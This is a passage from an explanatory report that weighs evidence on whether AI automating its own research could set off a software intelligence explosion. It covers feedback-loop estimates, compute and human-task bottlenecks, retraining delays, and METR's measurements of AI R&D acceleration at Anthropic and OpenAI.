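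On these figures, the gain per point has to become about 1.7 times as large, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. They consider the link from more capable AI to faster discovery of algorithms the most uncertain.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam's main evidence that the loop is weak comes from inside OpenAI. Per researcher, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If experiments rose as a power of tokens, the power was only about 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens.

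Naam also points out that OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At an 80% success rate, they could handle research tasks of about 15 minutes, while Naam estimates that a similar model could handle tasks of roughly four hours on METR's tests. He acknowledges that the tasks differ but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Anthropic has reported that more powerful AI was key to keeping up its current pace. This would be expected if β is large, because much of the extra help goes into offsetting harder problems.

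The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a related argument about cost, summarized on Noahpinion, the blog that published Naam's posts. They found that AI progress has accelerated, but research spending has grown so quickly that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

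Naam writes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake. He would change his mind if AI produced a major conceptual breakthrough that improved the returns.

### Whether the two camps measure the same thing

Much of the disagreement comes from considering the loop at different times. Estimates of *r* describe what would happen if AI did all the research, while Naam's 5 to 10 describes the loop as it works now, with people still doing a large part of the research.

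Both can be right. Suppose again that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so *r* is 1.5. If people still do most of the work, a 1% gain in AI efficiency might raise the total amount of research by only 0.1%. The loop then has a strength of 0.06, well short of the 0.4 needed for acceleration. After full automation, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the amount of research by 1%, so the strength becomes 0.6, which is enough for acceleration even though λ and β haven't changed. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold for an explosion, and expect the gap to keep narrowing.

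Rising costs are also compatible with either view. In the same example, each doubling of efficiency takes 74% more researcher-months than the last but happens 13% sooner, because the workforce has doubled. It also costs less, because the company uses the same chips for less time. When people do the research, the company has to pay for every increase in effort, so each doubling costs more. Garicano and Imas's finding is good evidence that β is above zero, but Eth, Davidson and Tadepalli all assume that already. To rule out an explosion, β would have to be larger than λ.

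Naam's argument about λ does apply after full automation. He thinks adding AI researchers would do much less than the believers assume. By his account, Eth and Davidson's illustrative model assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so λ is 1. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labor makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which would put λ at about 1.4.

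Suppose that automation gives a company a thousand times as many researchers of the same quality. The effect on the pace of research depends enormously on λ:

| λ | Increase in pace from 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.1, as in OpenAI's tokens and experiments | 2 times |
| 0.6, as in the examples above | 63 times |
| 1, as in Eth and Davidson's illustration | 1,000 times |
| 1.4, as in Chan and colleagues | About 14,000 times or more |

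The last figure is hard to believe, so a λ of 1.4 can't plausibly hold over such a wide range. λ also affects how quickly an explosion would develop. With the same *r* and starting pace, the time progress takes to become ten times faster is inversely proportional to λ. If λ were 0.6, Chan and colleagues' year and a half would become about three and a half years.

Naam's own reading of the experiments with many AI agents is even less favorable than a low λ. He finds that the agents' ability to solve hard problems grows roughly with the logarithm of their number, or more slowly. Suppose each doubling of the AI workforce adds as much research as the original workforce did, and β is 0.4. Progress would speed up to about 1.7 times its original pace after three doublings of efficiency, but it would return to about its original pace after eight and keep slowing down.

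This is the strongest part of the sceptics' case, but the experiments mostly test how much better a group of agents does on one hard problem, which is narrower than what λ measures. An AI company has thousands of problems to work on, and Naam accepts that more agents can solve many separate problems faster. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That shows a large group can solve a very hard problem, but as Naam points out, it doesn't show how much the last 9,000 agents contributed.

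Companies can run AI researchers faster instead of running more of them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, estimates that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it works about ten times faster and never stops. With λ at 0.6, 50 times as many researchers would speed up progress only about tenfold. If every researcher worked 50 times faster and experiments kept up, progress would be 50 times faster, with no more duplication than before. Evidence about large groups of agents has little bearing on gains from speed.

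Token and experiment counts measure λ even less well. Tokens measure how much a company uses its AI, and a researcher may spend most of them on work of little value. The number of experiments depends on how many chips are free to run them, and it doesn't reflect how well the experiments were chosen. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold also depends on how much more capable the models became, not on token use. With a 1.6-fold rise in productivity, the loop would pass the 15% test if the models gained three points on the Epoch index but fail if they gained four.

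AI companies could narrow the disagreement with data they already have. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also ask how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories and what share of technical advances AI produces. In Tadepalli's model, the most valuable number to know is how quickly the leading models are getting cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

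## How computing power, human-only tasks and training time could limit the feedback

A company with millions of AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. It might also need people for whatever AI couldn't do, and it would have to wait while each new model trained. Any of these limits could slow the feedback loop or stop it from accelerating, even if *r* is above 1.

### More researchers, the same chips

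Researchers usually find out whether an idea works by training a model with it. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows but the stock of chips doesn't, so each researcher has less and less computing power for experiments. How much this matters depends on whether research labor and computing power are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if researchers can replace experiments with extra thought, for example by choosing more carefully what to test. They are complements if every good idea eventually needs a large test, in which case extra researchers mostly wait for chips.

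Economists measure how easily labor can replace computing power with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of computing power. If σ is below 1, computing power caps the pace of research, however many researchers a company has.

The maximum speedup could still be large. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a σ of about 0.83, at which unlimited superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. If labor and computing power have equal weight in the same formula, a thousand times as many researchers speed up research about tenfold, and a million times as many speed it up 24-fold. At a σ of 0.5, however, the maximum speedup is only twofold.

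In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company that can easily replace employees with computing power will buy much more of it per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix.

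They got opposite answers from two versions of the model. When they counted all the computing power available for research, σ was 2.58, so labor and computing power were strong substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The answers differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive.

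Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu knew how computing power was split between research and training at only one company in one year, and they applied that split to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate depends on how computing power is priced. With a different pricing method, σ fell from 2.58, which is above the threshold, to 0.89, which is below it, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in all such checks.

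A σ of exactly 1 is an intermediate case. Extra labor always helps, but less than extra labor and computing power together. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, which leaves a third for labor. In this case, they would cut all their estimates of *r* to a third, which puts every central estimate below 1. Their estimate for language models, the highest of the three, shows how much depends on σ:

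| σ | What an explosion requires | Result for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | *r* above 1 | 1.89, so it can happen |
| Exactly 1 | *r* times labor's share of spending above 1 | About 0.63, so it can't |
| Below 1 | Ideas that get easier to find over time | It can't, because ideas get harder to find |

If ideas got easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

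### Whether small experiments are enough

Which version of the model is right depends largely on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Suppose a company has enough chips to run one full-size experiment at a time, but experiments a thousandth of the size are just as informative. It can then run 1,000 of them at once. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for each experiment, and for the full training run, by the same factor. If useful experiments must stay at a thousandth of full size, the company can therefore still run only 1,000 at once, whether it has a thousand AI researchers or a billion. To get past this limit, the researchers would have to learn to rely on smaller and smaller experiments.

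*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* objects that σ describes only how labor and computing power combine at a given moment. Even if a company can't speed up research much now by adding labor, the ideas it accumulates may later make the same chips more productive. This is a good reply if useful experiments stay the same size as models improve, because each gain in efficiency then lets the company run more experiments. It is much weaker if experiments have to grow with the models.

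Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to larger ones, and that further research might improve these extrapolations. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Conversely, training a model to reason before it answers would probably have been a waste of time with an early model like GPT-2, but became very important once models were larger.

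The same newsletter describes experiments that compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. A researcher who ran only the smaller test would have greatly underestimated the transformer and missed that its advantage was growing. Extending the trend to 10²³ calculations would make the transformer more than 20,000 times as efficient. The newsletter calls this extrapolation heroic, as none of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ calculations.

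If some software progress depends on ever larger training runs, as the lowest of Tadepalli's efficiency measurements also suggests, a company with a fixed stock of chips would lose that part of the progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calculates that if software would have improved only half as fast without growth in training compute, *r* is half as large as existing estimates imply. Forethought, a research group that generally finds an intelligence explosion plausible, says this could very plausibly prevent one.

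An Epoch AI newsletter also leans toward strong compute bottlenecks, but still gives roughly a 15% chance that software could become 100,000 times more efficient in a year. One reason to doubt that the bottlenecks are strong is that much recent progress seems to have come from better training data, which may depend less on scale than new model designs do.

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should now run experiments. A company could randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and compare how much each group discovers. It could also test how often an algorithm that works in small training runs still works in large ones. The transformer comparison is a small version of this second test. Epoch AI has since called for similar experiments at larger scales, and for studies of how computing shortages affect progress. Testing whether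 ideas work at the largest scale takes as much computing power as a leading company's training run, so few organizations could do it.

### Work that only people can do

If AI speeds up part of a job, the rest of the job limits the gain. Suppose that AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, while people do the remainder at the old speed. Then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

For example, AI might do 80% of a 100-hour research project 100 times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 48 minutes, but the other 20 hours remain, so the project takes 20.8 hours and the total speed-up is about 4.8. Even an AI that did its part instantly would raise this only to 5. It would be much more useful to automate some of the remaining work:

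| Share of the work AI does | Total speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Total speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

The formula assumes that researchers do the same mix of work as before. In practice they change that mix, for instance by running analyses that used to take too much programming. In METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, a researcher who produces eight times as much code becomes about 2.8 times as productive. This figure hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less of their time on coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding more than eight times as productive to yield the same eightfold output. But the extra code is also worth less, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

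The task people most often expect to stay with humans is research judgment, or "taste", which means choosing problems worth working on and guessing which ideas will succeed. Cunningham and colleagues use AI's lack of taste as their example of how human labor could become the bottleneck. Taste is also hard to teach to a model because, as Forethought notes, AI companies have abundant examples of code but far fewer of good research taste. It matters more when computing power is scarce, because a company that runs fewer useless experiments learns more from the same chips.

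Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI now does well. The comparison is convincing for problems with a quick, automatic score, such as making a program run faster or reducing a small model's errors. AI systems can try a change, measure the result and learn from it, as they do in mathematics. The comparison is less convincing for deciding what to do with a company's largest training run. A bad decision there can waste months, rather than the computing time lost on a failed proof, and nobody can repeat the decision thousands of times to learn what works best.

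AI systems already show some research judgment. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which these systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. An automated system also came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. People may therefore remain necessary for various difficult tasks, not just the most creative ones.

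Tasks that still need humans don't have to stop an explosion if AI keeps taking them over quickly enough, which is what Tadepalli's capability condition requires. In the formula above, each halving of the human share doubles the limit. If automation stalls at 95%, the limit stays at 20 times, however capable AI becomes at the automated tasks.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. They model the whole economy, with progress in one field of research helping other fields and higher output paying for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a mathematical singularity within six years.

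The simulation shows that human-only tasks need not prevent an explosion, but it doesn't show that automation will be fast enough. Chan and colleagues say there is no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress. The simulation also includes feedback from hardware and the wider economy, so it is not evidence that software alone could produce an explosion.

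### Waiting for the next model

A full training run can take three months or more. If every generation of AI needed one, Ord's minimum generation time would be about three months, and the loop could complete at most about four generations a year, no matter how quickly AI researchers found improvements. Progress could then speed up further only if each generation brought a larger gain.

However, a company can choose to shorten its training runs. When training becomes twice as efficient, the company usually uses the gain to train a more capable model, but it could instead train an equally capable one in half the time. Eth and Davidson point out that efficiency gains could shorten both experiments and training runs in this way. After five such halvings, a three-month run would take about three days, but the company would have used a 32-fold efficiency gain for speed instead of capability.

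Davidson estimates the effect of this choice in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. In his median estimate, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, the company must also halve its training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so retraining makes the acceleration about 20% slower. The effect is larger if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. For example, if a single doubling of efficiency would otherwise double the pace, retraining means that two are needed. The calculation assumes that a company can spread training over its chips well enough to finish sooner.

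A second model in the same note gives much longer delays. It starts when AI takes over the research, with algorithms becoming twice as efficient every month, about ten times today's pace. Davidson calculated how long capability would take to become infinite, which he uses as a convenient end point and not as a prediction:

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
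|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the second calculation, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20% longer in the first. The results differ because the first calculation assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time of full automation. The second assumes that full automation happens suddenly, while runs still last a month or more. Davidson concludes that retraining wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, but that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if runs still take about three months when it begins.

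Companies can also improve a model without training a new one, which is an important exception to this conclusion. They can give it better tools and instructions, make it cheaper to run, or train it further on particular skills. Many of these changes take effect almost immediately, and Davidson's models leave them out. Epoch AI lists estimates that individual improvements of this kind are usually worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, and that the first reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on some tests. But nobody knows how many such improvements can be made to one model. If they run out after a few months, the company must again wait for a training run.

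Some research also has to happen in order. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The usual equation for research has no such limit, so estimates based on it can greatly exaggerate how quickly a sudden increase in AI labor would produce progress.

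### Running short of data

AI models have learned mostly from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, new internet data will no longer be enough to sustain even today's pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies now address this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, but in fields such as biology, feedback from the real world is slower, noisier and more expensive.

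Forethought also expects that once AI does the research, models will no longer be able to improve by copying human experts. They would have to master methods that AI had just invented, without the millions of human-written explanations and examples that exist for today's methods. AI systems could write their own training material, but this would take time and computing power.

Forethought argues that these problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. If successive steps would have taken 6, 4 and 3 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 9, 6 and 4.5 months, so each is still shorter than the last. If good training material instead became harder to produce with every step beyond human ability, the steps could stop getting shorter. Forethought also considers it plausible that a data shortage could delay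 the automation of AI research, since companies may have to record or construct examples of most of what their researchers do.

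## Whether AI progress is speeding up now

Over a short period, a one-off step up in AI progress looks much like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. Take an index of AI ability on which exponential progress makes a straight line. Suppose that the best score has risen by 8 points a year for several years, and then rises by 14 points in the latest year. At least three explanations fit these numbers equally well, though they imply very different futures:

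| Explanation | Gain last year | Gain next year |
|---|---|---|
| The old pace plus a single jump of 6 points | 14 | 8 |
| A new, steady pace | 14 | 14 |
| A pace that rises by 75% every year | 14 | 24.5 |

The extra 6 points could also be partly luck, because test scores contain errors and each company trains only a few leading models a year. Forecasters need a longer record, or evidence about what caused the change, to choose between the explanations before next year's results come in.

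### Testing curves on unseen data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares such explanations on four measures. The first two are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. The third combines mathematics tests ranging from school competitions to research-level problems. The fourth comes from WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools.

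To put easy and hard mathematics tests on one scale, the researchers gave each model an ability θ (theta), and each question a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*. They assumed that a model answers a question correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

If *a* is 1, a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units higher. A computer finds the values that best match the models' actual answers. This kind of index can keep rising after models have mastered the easy tests, because harder questions still show differences between them.

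The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means no acceleration. They took the logarithm of the time horizon first, so a straight line for that measure means exponential growth. The second used separate lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The third was a line that could bend once. Four more curved upward smoothly, and the last was a hyperbola, which has a mathematical singularity.

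A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly. The researchers therefore fitted each curve to the early models only and measured its error on the later ones. They repeated this, moving one more model into the early group each time. They ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. They also checked whether removing data points changed the ranking, and counted any curve that ranked first in at least 5% of these checks as close to the best.

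Three of the four measures accelerated relative to a straight line from 2023 onward. On those three, the pair of lines predicted best overall, with scores jumping when reasoning models appeared and then rising two to three times as fast as before. For any single measure, several of the upward curves predicted about as well, so a precise growth rate can't be determined from the study. On WeirdML, the straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies have not trained their models to work under WeirdML's tight limits. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

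AI doing AI research probably contributed little to this acceleration, because it began in 2024, when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code. A better explanation is that companies had found a new way to train models and to use computing power while the models answer. The three measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train models intensively, so progress in other work may not have sped up as much.

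### METR's study of Anthropic

Progress at Anthropic seems to have accelerated again around October 2025, when its models could already write code on their own for hours. This second acceleration is more likely than the first to reflect self-improvement. The nonprofit METR examined it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR's researchers worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

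METR saw far more than outsiders usually do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

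The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which also draws on evidence it could not publish, judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

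METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Since the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, that share would mean AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times. People still direct the work, and staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

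The timing is slightly awkward for this account. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. If the total speed-up has stayed near 1.9 all year, those other causes must have faded at about the rate at which AI's contribution rose. Alternatively, the total speed-up may itself be rising, which METR considers possible, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

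METR also looked for anything that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got new information.

Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. This matters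 most for the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it.

### Disputes about the factor of two

The published scores are also consistent with a smaller speedup. Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that if one allows for such a jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR did not rely mainly on the test scores, which are just the part of the evidence that Anthropic left in. He may well be right, but people who haven't seen the other evidence can't use it to choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

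Three unreleased models make it harder to explain all the recent progress as a jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training ended between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could still fit a jump in ability at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but that this explanation fails once the internal models are included. Including them also raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR repeated its calculation with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and without certain models, and nearly every version gave a figure of around two.

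Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its acceleration looks smaller when one compares its models with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR says this could be because Anthropic started from behind or because its rivals tuned their models more closely to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace could have doubled without the best AI improving any faster. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

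Garicano and Imas find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This does not quite contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the cause. Companies also spend on staff, data, computing power for experiments, and running the AI agents themselves.

METR also acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. It adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. On the other hand, the improvement in Anthropic's mathematics scores has hardly sped up, even though AI has settled problems during that period that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If the index misses some of that improvement, 1.9 could be too low.

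### How much faster researchers work

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a 12-fold gain in employees' productivity doesn't speed up the company 12-fold. Employees still have to wait for experiments to finish, for example.

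People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results of a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is little evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed in 2026, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

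Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 rested partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing could have influenced the answers. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

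Counts of finished work don't rely on memory, but they don't measure what the work is worth. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers added eight times as much code per day to its products as before they had AI agents. The Decoder reports that the company said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March, their median estimate of the gain from the preview version of Mythos was fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone make an Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though AI can easily produce long-winded code, and others at METR disagree with him.

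OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports median answers of 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are still survey answers, but a choice between two useful things is easier to judge than a multiple of one's own productivity. A team that would give up 40% of its staff values the agents about as much as a two-thirds increase in the remaining staff. That is far below a 12-fold gain, though the question covers only three months and teams might struggle to adjust to suddenly losing their tools.

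### The time horizon and its critics

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, covers public models from all the leading companies. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, with the success rate falling from near 100% to near 0% as tasks take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. The original study found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold each year.

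In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) estimate that the best AI time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

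AI models do much worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the record on those tasks is still too short to show whether the improvement is accelerating.

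Time horizon estimates are quite uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is almost four doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the current pace. The range is this wide because METR had few tasks long enough to show where such a model begins to fail.

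The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. METR had averaged the times of people who succeeded and treated the result as exact, even when few people had tried the task or some had failed. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged.

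METR's trend could still understate how fast time horizons have grown if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers. They would have finished sooner than typical testers, making the longest tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He says METR based its human completion times on a small, unrepresentative group and used contrived tasks. He quotes METR's own list of ways the original tasks differ from real work: a computer scores every answer, no other agents interfere, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom do much harm. These criticisms are strongest against the claim that "27 hours" means AI can replace an employee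 for more than half a working week, and weaker against the trend, unless the gap between test tasks and real ones has been growing.

A study in METR's *Notes* gives some idea of the size of the gap between passing a benchmark and writing code that a software project would accept. Project maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests, and would have rejected about half of them.

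### What happens inside the companies

Data from Google show the same gap that Naam found between OpenAI's real research tasks and METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that AI could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmark scores gave task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long, or almost nine hours, for OpenAI.

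Part of this gap comes from how people estimate task lengths. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times faster. A task that counts as two and a half hours in METR's data could therefore count as 15 minutes inside OpenAI. If the full tenfold correction applies, the remaining gap at OpenAI is about 3.3-fold, which is less than two doublings, or roughly six months of progress at METR's rate.

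Naam's more important claim is that reliable performance inside OpenAI is also growing much more slowly than the benchmarks predict. OpenAI's own figures support him, but only at high success rates. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two figures gives these rough task lengths:

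| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At a 50% success rate, the task length doubled about every five months, which is very fast but somewhat slower than METR's current trend. At 80%, it barely grew. The agents became able to finish much longer tasks some of the time, but they did not become much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are only approximate because they extend the curve well beyond the data behind it, though the October figure agrees with Naam's.

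The difference matters for self-improvement. A researcher who can quickly check an agent's work benefits a lot even if the agent succeeds only half the time, because failed attempts waste little time. An AI that runs research by itself needs to be much more reliable, because it has to get a long chain of steps right or at least notice its own failures. OpenAI also found that success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

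### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development. In August 2026 it still believed it was below the threshold, but Benzinga (2026) reports that it had become less sure because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured all of its models' improvement.

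METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It said only that it was evaluating the implications.

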